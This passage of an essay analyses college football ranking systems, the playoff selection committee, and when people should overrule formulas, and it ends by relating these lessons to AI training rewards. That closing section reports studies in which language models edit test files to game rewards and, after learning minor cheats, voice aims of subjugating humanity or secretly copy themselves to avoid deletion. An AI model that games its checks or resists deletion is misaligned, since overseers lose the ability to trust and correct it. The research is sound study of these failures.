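The commissioners could have dropped the computers and kept the polls, but they probably saw that the polls had problems too, since coaches had a stake in the result and some Harris voters hadn't watched the teams. A committee can study the teams more closely and have members with a conflict of interest leave the room. The NCAA already used one for its basketball tournament. A playoff with more places also made each mistake less harmful than it would have been in 2002.

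### A new judge and a larger field

The committee and the four-team field arrived together, so either could have caused a drop in complaints after 2014. The old standings help separate the two effects. Miami in 2000, USC in 2003, Auburn in 2004 and Texas in 2008 all finished third in the BCS standings, and Oregon finished fourth in 2001. A four-team playoff using the BCS formula as it stood would have admitted all of them. A committee choosing only two teams in 2004 would still have had to leave out an unbeaten one.

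The larger field moved the argument to the last available place. Texas and California had already disputed fourth place in 2004, when it guaranteed a spot in a lucrative bowl game, and in 2023 the committee left an unbeaten Florida State out of its four. The playoff's growth to 12 teams for the 2024 season is a cleaner test of the effect of field size, because the committee still chose the teams. The teams just outside the field now have much weaker claims to a place. In 2026 the first two left out were USC and Alabama, according to Focal News' *Georgia, Utah, Notre Dame and Wake Forest Earn Top Seeds* (2026), and Alabama had lost three of its 12 games.

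A larger field also makes the last spot harder to fill correctly. If the strengths of 138 teams follow a bell curve, the expected gap between the 12th and 13th teams is only about a quarter of the gap between the second and third. The committee is therefore more likely to misorder teams at the cutoff, but a team it wrongly excludes is less likely to be the best in the country. The field will double to 24 next season, and the major conferences will give up their championship games, according to the Associated Press's *SEC title game to end as College Football Playoff expands* (2026).

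### Who votes, and who has to leave the room

The 2026 committee has six current athletic directors, four former head coaches, two former players and a former sportswriter. The College Football Playoff's 2026 *CFP Selection Committee Protocol and Voting Process* sets three-year terms that members normally can't renew. The playoff's management committee, mainly the conference commissioners, picks the chair.

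A member must step aside from decisions about any university that pays the member or employs a close relative in its football program or senior administration. Members with a looser tie, such as having played for a team, may stay in the room but can't vote on that university. The playoff's protocol forbids these members to speak, but College Football Playoff's *CFP Selection Committee Prepares for 2026-27 Season* (2026) allows it.

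Committee members can't rank their own teams. When a member's team is among those up for ranking, the member can't rank any of the others in that group either, which prevents them from helping their team by marking down its closest rivals. This policy is much stricter than that of the coaches' poll, in which coaches could rank their own teams. Nine of the 13 original members had at least one recusal in 2014 (Dinich, 2014, *Recusal policy affects nine voters*), and all 13 members have at least one in 2026.

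The recusal policy doesn't cover conferences. The 2026 chair, Hunter Yurachek, is athletic director at Arkansas, which belongs to the Southeastern Conference (SEC). He sits out decisions about Arkansas and Appalachian State but can vote on the other 15 SEC teams. Kotchen and Potoski found that coaches favoured other teams in their conference as well as their own team, which is some reason to expect a similar bias on the committee. But excluding members from every decision about their conference would remove several members from most votes.

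### Seven rounds of voting

The committee builds its ranking of 25 teams from the top down. Each member first lists 30 teams, and any team that at least three members list stays under consideration. The protocol then sets out seven rounds, each with two steps:

1. Each member lists the six best remaining teams in no particular order, and the six with the most votes form a pool.
2. Each member ranks the pool from one to six. The committee adds up these ranks, and the four teams with the lowest totals take the next four places.

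The two teams left over stay in the pool for the next round, so members add only four new ones. After the first 16 places, the committee fills three at a time. Members can also vote to reopen a group of teams they have already ranked.

Small pools let members compare a few similar teams, which is easier than putting 25 in order at once. But adding up ranks can still produce odd results. Suppose seven members rank team X first and team Y second, while the other six rank Y first and X fourth. X's total is 31 and Y's is 20, so Y finishes ahead with the lower total even though most members prefer X. If X and Y were the only teams in the pool, X would win, 19 to 20.

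One committee member also has more power than a coach did. A member who ranks a rival sixth in the pool instead of second worsens its average rank by 0.31 places (4 divided by 13). In 2004, a coach who left a rival off the ballot instead of ranking it second lowered it by about 0.39 places in the coaches' poll but only 0.13 in the formula, because the poll made up a third of it.

Chance also matters more with 13 voters. If independent judgements of a team typically differ from the average by two places, the average of 13 ballots has a typical error of 0.55 places, compared with 0.15 for 175 ballots. Members may make up for this by studying teams more closely. According to College Football Playoff's *CFP Selection Committee Convenes for Spring Orientation in Nashville* (2026), they use coaches' film, which takes 30 to 40 minutes per game, so a member could watch one game for each of 30 teams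 in 15 to 20 hours a week. But members also debate the teams before voting, so one person's mistake can spread to the rest.

All of the committee's ballots are secret. The coaches' association, by contrast, began publishing its final ballots in 2005, which allowed outsiders to measure the coaches' bias. CBS Sports' *College Football Playoff executive director stands behind 'ethical, deliberate, detailed' voting process* reports that Bill Hancock, then the playoff's executive director, winced at a committee member's anonymous explanation of a vote from 2023. Secrecy protects members from the kind of pressure that drove the AP out of the BCS, but it also hides any favouritism.

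### Written criteria and the return of margins

The protocol instructs the committee to select "the best teams". To separate comparable teams, members consider schedule strength, head-to-head results, results against common opponents, and other factors such as injuries to key players. In 2014 the list also included conference championships. None of these factors has a stated weight.

The list also mixes the two standards that the BCS never separated. A head-to-head win is an achievement, while an injury likely to affect the playoff matters only for prediction. Two members could therefore follow the protocol faithfully and rank the same teams in opposite orders.

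Members compare results against common opponents "without incenting margin of victory". The 2002 ban had the same aim, but it applied to calculations, whereas the committee's 13 members know every score and are asked not to reward large wins. Their schedule-strength rating, from SportSource Analytics, also includes scoring differential, according to WDEF's *New 12 Team CFB Playoff Format*. NBC Sports, reporting on a practice selection held for journalists, found that the rating is based on an estimate of every team's strength that counts margins up to 24 points.

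This creates a weaker incentive than coaches had before 2002, and a partly different one. A team that wins by 24 instead of 10 raises its own strength estimate, which improves the schedule rating of every team that plays it. It also makes its opponent look weaker, which slightly lowers its own schedule rating. The higher schedule ratings therefore go mainly to its conference rivals, so a conference gains when its teams beat outsiders heavily. A coach may not care about helping rivals, but committee members can see the team's own estimated strength in much of their data, which gives the coach a more direct reason to keep scoring.

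### Record strength

The first 12-team field, in 2024, included only three SEC teams. During that season, SEC commissioner Greg Sankey posted figures online showing how hard the conference's schedules were, Sports Illustrated reported. The SEC gave reporters more material on schedule difficulty at its annual meetings the following spring, according to OutKick's *College Football Playoff Changes Formula*.

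That August, College Football Playoff (2025) announced two changes to the committee's data. The existing schedule measure would give more weight to games against strong opponents, and members would receive a new measure called *record strength*. It rewards a win over a strong team much more than a win over a weak one, and penalizes a loss to a weak team much more than a loss to a strong one.

The announcement gave no formula, but ratings of this kind usually compare a team's wins with the number another team would expect against the same schedule. BCF Toys' *2025 CFP Profiles* uses this method:

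record strength = actual wins − sum of a reference team's chances of winning each game

In the earlier scheduling example, a contender could play a weak team it would beat 98 percent of the time or the fifth-ranked team, which it would beat 70 percent of the time. If the reference team is 8 points weaker than the contender, it would beat the weak team about 94 percent of the time and the fifth-ranked team about 51 percent of the time.

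| Opponent | Credit for a win | Cost of a loss | Contender's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak team | +0.06 | −0.94 | +0.04 |
| Fifth-ranked team | +0.49 | −0.51 | +0.19 |

The hard game is now worth almost five times as much as the easy one. Under the BCS formula used from 2004, a contender's best choice was often the easy game. Record strength corrects that for any team better than the reference team, because the better team's advantage usually counts for more in close games. A team worse than the reference team still does better to choose the easy game, because it can expect to lose ground in either game and to lose more in the hard one.

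Choosing the reference team is also a judgement about what teams deserve. Suppose team A wins all 12 games against weak opponents, while team B wins 10 of 12 against six weak opponents and six strong ones. An average team would beat the weak opponents 75 percent of the time and the strong ones 23 percent. An elite team would beat them 99 and 77 percent of the time, respectively.

| Reference team | Team A (12–0) | Team B (10–2) |
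|---|---|---|
| Average | +3.0 | +4.1 |
| Elite | +0.1 | −0.6 |

B has the better record when measured against an average team, but A does when measured against an elite one. BCF Toys publishes results for elite, good and average reference teams, so readers can see how much the choice of reference team matters. Its tables also list these results beside the official ranks for every season since 2007, so readers can compare how closely the BCS standings and the committee followed teams' results.

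The committee put five SEC teams in the 2025 field, two more than the year before. OutKick concluded that the conference had seemingly gotten what it wanted, though the playoff said the new measures came from a six-month review. The timing fits both explanations, and the extra places could reflect a better season.

### Strength of conference and the 2026 selections

For 2026 the committee received another measure, *strength of conference*. Marcello (2026), in *Data shows the CFP committee is boosting the SEC more than ever*, reported for CBS Sports that the SEC had lobbied hard for it in the off-season and had benefited from it far more than any other conference. Neither the written protocol nor the playoff's preseason announcement mentions the measure.

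A conference-wide average is a crude way to judge one team. The SEC has 16 members, and a team that plays nine conference games does not play six of the other 15. In late 2024 the highest-ranked SEC team, Texas, had the 32nd-hardest schedule in the country and the easiest in its conference, according to ABC News' *College playoff bracket offers last dress rehearsal*. A conference average would credit such a team for games that its rivals played. The schedule and record-strength measures already include the conference opponents a team faced, so adding a conference average also risks counting those games twice.

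Sankey defends the conference as unusually deep. He told an interviewer that its teams' losses were partly about "the depth of talent and the strength of competition", as quoted by DawgNation. He has a point, because every game inside a conference gives one of its teams a loss. The SEC moved from eight conference games to nine in 2026, which guaranteed its members eight more losses in total. If the committee mostly counted losses, it would punish the conference for scheduling harder games. *Greg Sankey Raises Red Flag Over CFP's View of SEC Schedules* (Hodges, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Sankey called his talks with playoff officials on this subject "unsatisfactory".

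By late November the committee was ranking SEC teams highly. Sports Illustrated's *SEC Is Pulling Away From the Big Ten* (2026) noted that Georgia, with one loss, was first, ahead of unbeaten Utah. The three highest-ranked two-loss teams and the two highest-ranked four-loss teams were also from the SEC. The conference's top-25 teams had an average rank of 12th, compared with about 17th for those in the Big Ten, the other of the two richest conferences.

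These averages are a poor test of favouritism because they leave out unranked teams. A conference with one team in second place and 15 outside the top 25 would have an average rank of two. The comparison of teams with the same number of losses is more useful, but it assumes the losses were equally bad, which the SEC disputes.

The final selections were less favourable to the SEC. Alabama, sixth in late November, lost to Auburn and fell seven places, and the committee left it out after a 9–3 regular season, according to Sports Illustrated's *Alabama Misses College Football Playoff for Second Time in Three Years* (2026). WTKS's *CFP Playoff Field Revealed* (2026) gives the full field:

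| Conference | Teams selected |
|---|---|
| SEC | Georgia, Texas, Tennessee |
| Big 12 | Utah, Texas Tech, BYU |
| Atlantic Coast | Wake Forest, Miami |
| Big Ten | Iowa, Indiana |
| Smaller conferences | Boise State |
| Independent | Notre Dame |

The SEC got a quarter of the places, close to its share of the major-conference teams and no more than the Big 12 got. Its total fell by two from 2025, despite the new measure. The measure may still have improved some SEC teams' seeds, and it could have a larger effect on a 24-team field, where the committee has to compare more teams with three or four losses.

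### Telling bias from a correct judgement

The SEC might rank highly because the committee favours it or because its teams are better. One way to check is to compare the committee's rankings with computer rankings that ignore conference names. In November 2026, The Yardstick's *College Football Team Rankings Explained* (2026) gave the 16 SEC teams an average rank of 26th among all 138 teams, and the Big Ten teams an average of 41st. Its top 25 included ten SEC teams and six from the Big Ten.

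This computer ranking and the committee both put the SEC highest. But their agreement doesn't establish whether the committee rated the SEC too highly, or whether Georgia belonged above Utah. Like every computer ranking, this one has to compare conferences using the small number of games between them.

Those games are the most direct evidence. Early in the 2025 season, SEC teams won 35 of 38 games against outsiders, including ten of 12 against other major-conference teams and Notre Dame, according to Sports360AZ. If the teams in those 12 games had been evenly matched, the SEC would have won at least ten only about one time in 50. The result is good evidence that the SEC teams were stronger than their opponents, but weaker evidence about the conferences as a whole, because the games may have matched the SEC's best teams with ordinary opponents. Twelve games are also too few to measure how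 much better the SEC was, since the results are consistent with a true winning chance anywhere from about 52 to 98 percent.

Playoff results come too late to help with that year's selections, but they can test the committee's past judgement. CBS Sports' *After another humbling College Football Playoff showing* argues that the SEC's results no longer justify giving it the benefit of the doubt. But there are too few playoff games to test this quickly. Suppose the committee's ranks imply that SEC teams should win 60 percent of their playoff games against other conferences, but their true chance is 50 percent. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 190 games. At six such games a year, that is more than 30 seasons, during which both the committee and the teams would change completely.

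Kotchen and Potoski's method of comparing voters who ranked the same team would work better. Researchers could check whether committee members with ties to the SEC rank its teams higher than their colleagues do. They would need the ballots, which the committee keeps secret. The committee could protect its members by replacing the name on each ballot with the member's conference ties before giving the ballots to a researcher.

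This method wouldn't detect a bias that all 13 members share. The playoff could test for one before the season by giving members written profiles of invented teams, with records, opponents' ratings and statistics, and randomly assigning each profile to a conference. If members ranked the same profile higher with an SEC label, the label itself would be influencing them. Members might guess the purpose of the test and behave differently in November, but it would isolate the effect of the conference's name, which real seasons can't do.

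### What the conferences gained and gave up

A committee can consider things that the BCS formula couldn't, such as injuries, misleading final scores, and whether the late date of California's postponed game in 2004 should have mattered. The playoff argues that "no single algorithm or metric can replicate" this kind of discussion. Even if that is true, someone would have to test the committee's rankings against a formula's to learn which are better.

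Outsiders can no longer check the result the way Jerry Palm checked Colley's ranking. If a committee member misremembers a result or misreads a table, the secret ballot hides the mistake. The committee's data isn't public during the season either, which NBC Sports found made its controversial decisions hard to understand. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the data includes more than 1,000 data points. With so many to choose from, a chair can find a statistic after the vote to defend ranking almost any two similar teams in either order.

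Teams also have less notice of what will count. The weekly rankings and the chair's explanations give them some idea, but ABC News reported that in 2024 the chair, Warde Manuel, was noncommittal when reporters repeatedly asked what the committee was looking for. In 2025 the playoff reviewed how teams that don't play on the last weekend can still move in the final ranking, as Texas did in 2004. The committee decided that such moves should follow the evidence and didn't recommend a rule against them. The playoff announced the record-strength measure less than three months before the first ranking of the 2025 season, but universities had arranged many of that season's games years earlier.

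Vague criteria make some gaming harder. An athletic director can't calculate what a win is worth when no one has assigned it a value, and a coach can't know how many points are enough. But vague criteria also make it more worthwhile to lobby voters and the people who choose their data. Mack Brown lobbied individual voters in 2004. The SEC has lobbied over the measures that all 13 committee members see, and a successful campaign to change those can help every team in the conference for years, even if none of them wins another game.

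## When a person should overrule a formula

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case for overruling a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90 percent chance of a trip to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. A sensible person would abandon the 90 percent estimate, because the injury almost certainly rules out the trip. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data behind it.

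An *override* is a human decision that replaces a formula's result. The broken leg justifies one because it is certain, missing from the formula and nearly decisive. Few facts meet all three conditions, and a reviewer who acts on weaker ones can easily do harm. Suppose a formula gets 90 of 100 predictions right. A reviewer who reverses five of the ten wrong predictions but also five of the 90 right ones gains nothing. Overrides improve this formula's accuracy only if the reviewer's reason for stepping in occurs more than nine times as often when the formula is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg meets that standard, but an impression that the professor looked tired at lunch probably doesn't.

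A person needs less evidence to overrule a formula that barely favours one outcome. If the formula gives that outcome a 55 percent chance, the likelihood ratio against it only has to exceed about 1.2. The disputed BCS races were often this close, so a modest fact could have justified reversing the result. But in a close race, supporters of either team can usually find such a fact.

### What people do with the power

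Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' informal judgement with a statistical rule, and the rule did at least as well in every one. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) collected 136 such studies of human health and behaviour and found that the rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better than the experts in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and substantially worse in 6 to 16 percent. More experienced experts had no clear advantage, and experts did worse relative to the rules when they had interview data.

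Most of these studies compare an expert with a formula. They leave open whether someone who sees the formula's answer, and changes it only occasionally, could do better than either alone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this using 37,855 bail cases handled by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. A points system scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, the only risks the law allowed judges to consider. It recommended release in about 84 percent of cases. Judges could disagree for any reason, and they rejected 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

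Such decisions are hard to grade because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. A strict judge will also see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. The researchers addressed the first problem by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to similar defendants almost at random. For each risk score, some judges released nearly everyone at or below it, so the researchers could use those judges' cases to estimate how much misconduct would follow from releasing all such defendants. To account for differences in strictness, they compared each judge with the points system set to release the same share of defendants.

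On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the points system. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the system, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by picking their overrides at random. The roughly 10 percent who did better than the system overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage probably came from information the system lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

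The weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released fewer of the defendants who came next. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the drop reaching about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges did not react this way.

The judges may have had aims other than preventing misconduct, so some of their apparent mistakes may have been deliberate. But the results were similar for each kind of misconduct and for defendants of different races, ages and charges. A more serious limitation is that these judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, and people with time to investigate might do better. Angelova and colleagues cite evidence that physicians and their close relatives follow medication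 guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. They also cite a study in which the hiring managers who most often overrode a test ended up with worse employees.

### Florida State in 2023

Florida State's quarterback, Jordan Travis, suffered a season-ending leg injury on 18 November 2023. The team won its last two games without him, 24–15 at Florida and 16–6 against Louisville, and finished 13–0 as champion of the Atlantic Coast Conference. On 3 December the selection committee ranked it fifth, behind Michigan, Washington, Texas and Alabama. According to WPTV, Florida State was the first unbeaten major-conference champion to miss the playoff.

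No formula had an official role by then, but fans still calculated the BCS standings. These simulated standings had matched the committee's four teams in every earlier season of the playoff, according to Yardbarker's *College football rankings*, but in 2023 they included Florida State. The American Conservative put the team third with an estimated 0.887, ahead of Alabama on 0.868 and Texas in fifth. Another simulation, reported by Yardbarker, had Florida State fourth by a very small margin, also without Texas in the top four. So the committee chose Texas where the old formula would have chosen Florida State, even though most of the argument was about Alabama. The formula's four teams would have angered people too, because Texas had won at Alabama in September.

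The injury was certain, and no calculation based on wins and losses could include it directly. But it was much less decisive than Meehl's broken leg. If losing Travis made Florida State 7 points worse, its chance of beating a team that had been its equal would fall from 50 percent to 33 percent in the earlier model of victory margins, where luck moves a game by about 16 points.

Betting odds suggest that people expected the injury to matter. Florida State had been the favourite to reach the playoff, but two days after the injury, a bookmaker's prices implied a chance of about 27 percent (jordanpaytonsn1, 2023, *Jordan Travis out for season odds fallout*). But that figure reflected both the risk that the team would lose a game and the risk that the committee would mark it down even if it won.

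Florida State won both games without Travis, but Rivals' *CFP chair explains why committee put Alabama ahead of Florida State* reported that its offence failed to reach 225 yards in either. Luck alone moves the average margin of two games by about 11 points, so the scores couldn't show whether the team had become 7 points worse or hadn't changed. The Louisville game was also a poor guide to the playoff because Travis's replacement, Tate Rodemaker, missed it and the third-choice quarterback, Brock Glenn, played. A reporter pointed out on the committee's press call that Rodemaker would be available again for the playoff. An earlier injury would have given the committee more games to judge, and Travis said he wished his leg had broken earlier, according to Bleacher Report's *Jordan Travis on CFP Snub*.

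The injury should have counted only if the committee was choosing the best teams rather than the most deserving. Five days before the decision, Bill Hancock, the playoff's executive director, told reporters that "Most deserving is not anything in the committee's lexicon" (College Football Playoff, 2023). By that standard, the injury was relevant and the decision was defensible. But the injury was no reason to think less of Florida State's season, because it didn't undo any of the 13 wins. In its statement, Florida State accused the committee of choosing "predictive competitiveness over proven performance" (quoted in Hatter, 2023).

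The instructions didn't settle the matter either. When reporters repeated the 2023 selection as an exercise, the playoff's staff told them to pick the best teams without being predictive. Auerbach thought this was impossible, as she wrote in *A peek behind the curtain of the College Football Playoff selection committee*. Like the committee, the reporters left Florida State out, but they already knew its decision, so their agreement is weak support for it.

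Feldman mentions that organizers can use both standards by allowing for injuries when they seed teams. A playoff could then still admit teams for what they achieved. This would have made little difference in a field of four, since Florida State would probably have been the lowest seed anyway, but it could work well in a field of 12 or 24.

### What the 63–3 loss shows

Florida State went to the Orange Bowl instead and, with more than half its starters missing, lost to Georgia, 63–3. Some people still took the loss as proof that the committee had been right. On3's *Short-handed Seminoles shellacked in Orange Bowl* (2023) counted 13 of Florida State's 22 starters missing, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution counted 12. Bleacher Report counted 29 absent scholarship players, including the top two quarterbacks, running backs and receivers. Georgia had lost players too, but the Journal-Constitution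 said most of them were minor ones.

Some of the absentees were injured, but DawgNation reported that eight healthy starters had chosen not to play. Many college players skip bowl games that have no title at stake, either to protect their professional careers or because they are changing universities. Most of those eight would presumably have played in the playoff, so the committee's decision helped weaken the team that people then used to judge the decision. A Georgia player, who was not a neutral judge, thought the full team would still have lost clearly, 38–17.

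The bail researchers could get around this kind of problem by comparing thousands of similar defendants, but Florida State was a single case. Alabama lost to Michigan, the eventual champion, in overtime, so it could clearly compete at that level, but we can't infer from its result how Florida State would have done in the playoff.

### Ohio State in 2014

Ohio State lost its first-choice quarterback before the 2014 season and his replacement in the last regular-season game. Its third choice, Cardale Jones, made his first start in the conference championship game, a 59–0 win over Wisconsin. The next day the committee ranked the team fourth, ahead of Baylor and Texas Christian, which also had one loss each. Ohio State then beat Alabama 42–35 and Oregon 42–20 to win the title.

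This is a good reason not to treat a quarterback's injury as a broken leg, but it doesn't prove that the committee was right about Ohio State, let alone wrong about Florida State. Suppose a healthy Ohio State had a 25 percent chance of winning the title, and a sceptic believed Jones reduced it to 10 percent. The title was then two and a half times as likely if the sceptic was wrong. Ohio State's win should make the sceptic less confident, but a team with a 10 percent chance does sometimes win.

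The two decisions may have followed the same reasoning. Ohio State's replacement quarterback won by 59 points and looked ready, while Florida State's offence struggled with both of its replacements. But if a team has one game to prove itself with a new quarterback, its coach has a strong reason to run up the score. A committee that judges teams this way brings back the incentive that the BCS tried to remove when it banned margin of victory from the computer rankings.

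Ohio State was also in the top four of the simulated standings. The committee knew about the injury in 2014 and still chose the same team the formula would have. Using an override well includes considering an unusual fact and deciding that it isn't strong enough to overrule the formula.

### Coaches who had to vote for the winner

In the 2003 season, coaches were not free to choose the top team in their final poll, because their association had agreed that members would put the winner of the BCS title game first. This committed them to LSU, although USC had led their poll before the bowls and then won the Rose Bowl. USC's coach, Pete Carroll, had already described the Rose Bowl as a game for the national championship, according to Roanoke College's *Ratings 12/02/03* (2003).

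In the 2003 season's final poll, the coaches were obligated to rank LSU first because it had won the BCS title game. They gave LSU 60 first-place votes and USC three. The sportswriters in the AP poll had no such obligation, and 48 of 65 chose USC. Some of the difference may reflect real disagreement, but the obligation probably explains most of it, so the coaches' poll is weak evidence of which team they thought was better.

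The three coaches who refused had an understandable complaint. Roanoke's ratings before the bowls put USC just 0.3 points ahead of LSU, so either team was a reasonable choice. But the coaches knew nothing about the two teams that couldn't have been foreseen when the rule was written. They disagreed with the rule itself, or with the pairing that had kept USC out of the game, and their association had accepted the rule beforehand. One of the three, Mike Bellotti of Oregon, also coached in USC's conference.

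A rule can set the consequences of a vote without dictating the vote itself. The rule telling coaches how to vote was meant to produce a single champion. The BCS could have done that by awarding its title to the winner of the game and letting the coaches publish their honest opinion separately.

### One result, the next rule or the whole formula

People who dislike a formula's result can overrule it once, change the formula for the future or stop using it. The BCS organizers never gave themselves the power to overrule a result, so they repeatedly changed the formula and eventually stopped using it.

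| Response | When it fits | Main risk | Example from college football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one result | A rare fact that the formula can't include | Favouritism | Leaving out a team that has lost its quarterback |
| Change the rule for next time | A fault that will recur | Fitting the rule to one odd case | Replacing poll ranks with vote shares in 2004 |
| Abandon the formula | Another method does better over many cases, or the formula measures the wrong thing | Losing a result that outsiders can check | Handing selection to the committee in 2014 |

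The quality-win bonus shows the risk of changing a formula to correct a single result. If the organizers had swapped Florida State and Miami in 2000, the correction would have ended with that season. Instead, they added the bonus, which almost put two-loss Colorado in the next title game. But the swap would have needed a better reason than Miami's win over Florida State, since Washington had beaten Miami.

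Timing can also turn a rule change into an override, as when the organizers corrected the schedule figures in November 1999 in a way that protected Virginia Tech. If they had waited until the following summer, the old rule would have decided the result. By contrast, the BCS was still following the formula when it corrected a wrong input in 2010 by adding the missing game to Colley's data, and it would have been wrong to wait.

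The case for abandoning the formula looks weaker in hindsight. If the simulations are right, the old formula would have chosen 39 of the 40 teams the committee picked in the ten seasons of the four-team playoff. The agreement may be partly circular, because the simulations used polls of voters who had seen the committee's weekly rankings.

### Conditions for a sound override

A person who overrules a formula should have information that the formula doesn't use. Travis's injury meets this condition. The coaches' complaint in 2003 doesn't, and neither does Alabama's harder schedule, which the committee also cited. The computer rankings already accounted for schedules, so counting Alabama's again as a reason to overrule them would repeat the double counting of the old BCS formula.

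The information should also be hard for teams to manipulate. When a reporter asked the committee's chair, Boo Corrigan, whether the decision would encourage teams to hide injuries, he replied that the subject had never come up (College Football Playoff, 2023). Since the 2025 season, playoff teams have had to report which players are available (College Football Playoff, *2025-26 CFP Student-Athlete Availability Reporting*, 2025). But the first report is due three days before each playoff game, long after the committee has chosen the field. Several conferences require their own reports during the season, which helps, though a team can still be vague about how long a player will be out.

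Whoever makes the decision should write down the reasons before learning the outcome. Corrigan explained the decision the day the committee made it, which was better than waiting for the bowl games, but his explanation was unclear. The committee had known about the injury for two weeks. It had ranked Florida State fifth just after Travis was hurt and fourth a week later, after the win at Florida, then moved the team down after another win. Asked what had changed, Corrigan said that other teams had played too, and that Alabama had beaten Georgia. That answer is coherent, since a team can drop without getting worse, but it makes the injury only one reason among several.

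Corrigan had also said on television that members discussed which teams a coach would or wouldn't want to play, and a reporter noted that this was not among the written criteria. Because the 13 members vote in secret, outsiders can't tell how much any of these reasons mattered. Senator Scott of Florida asked for the ballots, notes and messages the next day and again two weeks later (Scott, 2023). But if private messages were published, members might just stop writing things down. It would be more useful for the committee to publish a short forecast, for example that Florida State would be 10 points worse without Travis. Anyone could then compare the forecast with what usually happens to teams that lose their starting quarterback.

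The decision should belong to people with nothing to gain from it. By Scott's figures, missing the playoff cost Florida State and its conference $2 million. Corrigan was athletic director at North Carolina State, in the same conference, so he was defending a decision that went against his university's interest. Another member, Mitch Barnhart, was athletic director at Kentucky, in Alabama's conference. The committee's rules let both vote on the two teams. This doesn't show that either was biased, but not everyone on the panel was free of a stake in the outcome.

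A person deciding whether to overrule a formula also has a stake in avoiding blame. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges taking less of the blame for a bad outcome when they follow a recommendation. If so, people may let a formula's bad result stand because nobody can criticize them for following it. An organization that wants good overrides has to judge them by the reasons recorded at the time as well as by how they turned out.

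Someone should record each override and compare how it turned out with what the formula would have chosen. The four-team playoff produced only one disagreement in ten years, too few to judge by, but the larger field produces more. For 2025, the simulated standings that Hunte (2025) reported would have included Notre Dame and, by elimination, left out Miami. The committee chose Miami, which had beaten Notre Dame in August, and Miami reached the title game. That counts in the committee's favour, although nobody knows how Notre Dame would have done in its place.

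It would still take many seasons to learn much this way. The bail study had about 600 cases per judge, and even that was generally too few to tell reliably which individual judges were good. Committee members could build a record faster by forecasting every playoff game before it starts, which would give 11 results a year from a 12-team field. But this would only test how well they pick the best teams. An organization that wants to reward achievement can't score its overrides until it defines achievement.

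### Would overrides invite lobbying?

Once people know that a formula's result can be overturned, everyone who loses has a reason to ask for a change. In 2004, Texas coach Mack Brown had to persuade dozens of poll voters to move his team up. If a small panel had been able to overrule the standings, he could have focused on lobbying its members. Every contender has an injury, a bad call or an awkward kickoff time to mention, and the richest conferences can pay people to find them. With a fixed formula, the organizers can at least refuse such requests easily.

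The usual reply is to keep the power to overrule narrow and record every use of it. Before the season, the organizers could list the permitted grounds, which might include the loss of a starting quarterback. They could also set a deadline for evidence, require 10 of 13 votes and publish each request and decision. Most complaints would then be rejected immediately because they rest on grounds that aren't listed, such as a team's belief that it is playing well.

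The city in the bail study used something like this alongside the judges' open-ended power. Pretrial officers could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, while the judges departed from the algorithm in 18 percent. Almost all of the officers' recommendations were to detain, though, so even a narrow power can be used mostly in one direction. Researchers could see this pattern because the city kept records.

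The playoff already limits contact between conferences and the selection committee. According to College Football Playoff, two committee members gather information about each conference and may speak with its staff in only three video meetings during the season. At other times, the conference has to go through playoff employees. These limits make it harder to plead for a particular team in November, but they did not stop the SEC from campaigning in the off-season for the measures the committee uses. The organizers would therefore have to log requests to change the rules as well as requests to overrule them.

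## What carries over to rewards for AI systems

Developers who train AI systems go through the same cycle as the BCS organizers, but much faster. They write a reward function, train a system on it, find that the system has raised its score in an unintended way, and change the function or the task. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows how often this happens and provides evidence on most of the football lessons, though some of that evidence comes from tests of finished systems rather than from training.

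### How training turns a rare cheat into a habit

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a laboratory study of reward hacking. Language models had to solve mathematical problems in code, and they could edit both their own program and the file of tests that checked it, so they could earn the reward by solving the problem or by changing the tests. Researchers can tell which a model did because they can check a mathematical answer without those tests. During training, models that were able to solve the problems honestly switched to exploits that earned a high reward for little effort.

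A simplified version of training shows how this can happen. Suppose each round multiplies the frequency of each approach by its average reward, then rescales the frequencies to add up to one. If an honest attempt succeeds half the time and a cheat always succeeds, the odds of cheating double every round. A model that starts with one cheat in 100,000 attempts will be cheating most of the time after 17 rounds. If the model is skilled enough that honest attempts succeed 90 percent of the time, the same change still happens, but it takes 110 rounds. Tasks that are too hard are especially risky, because if honest attempts never succeed, cheating is the only behaviour that training can strengthen.

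The study covers only one kind of opportunity to cheat, a test file that the model can edit. It also found that examples of cheating in a model's earlier training data can give the model a habit of cheating, but it did not settle whether they lead to worse behavior.

Another experiment suggests that learning minor cheats can lead a model to worse behavior. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* describes models that learned from examples of minor cheating in low-stakes tasks, then cheated in more complex settings, such as a chess game. Some also gave answers about subjugating humanity, or tried to avoid deletion by secretly copying themselves. Running up the score in football has no known side effect like this. But these models imitated written examples, whereas a model in reinforcement learning discovers a cheat and earns a reward for it. The experiment therefore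 doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same result.

The side effects of reward hacking are also difficult to prevent. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training a model on invented documents, a way of giving it new beliefs, did not stop reward hacking from leading to wider misalignment. The researchers also asked the model for its opinion of reward hacking and had another AI system score the answers from 0 (strong disapproval) to 100 (strong approval). A developer who relied on such answers could mistake a change in what a model says for a change in what it does.

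### What the cheating tests count

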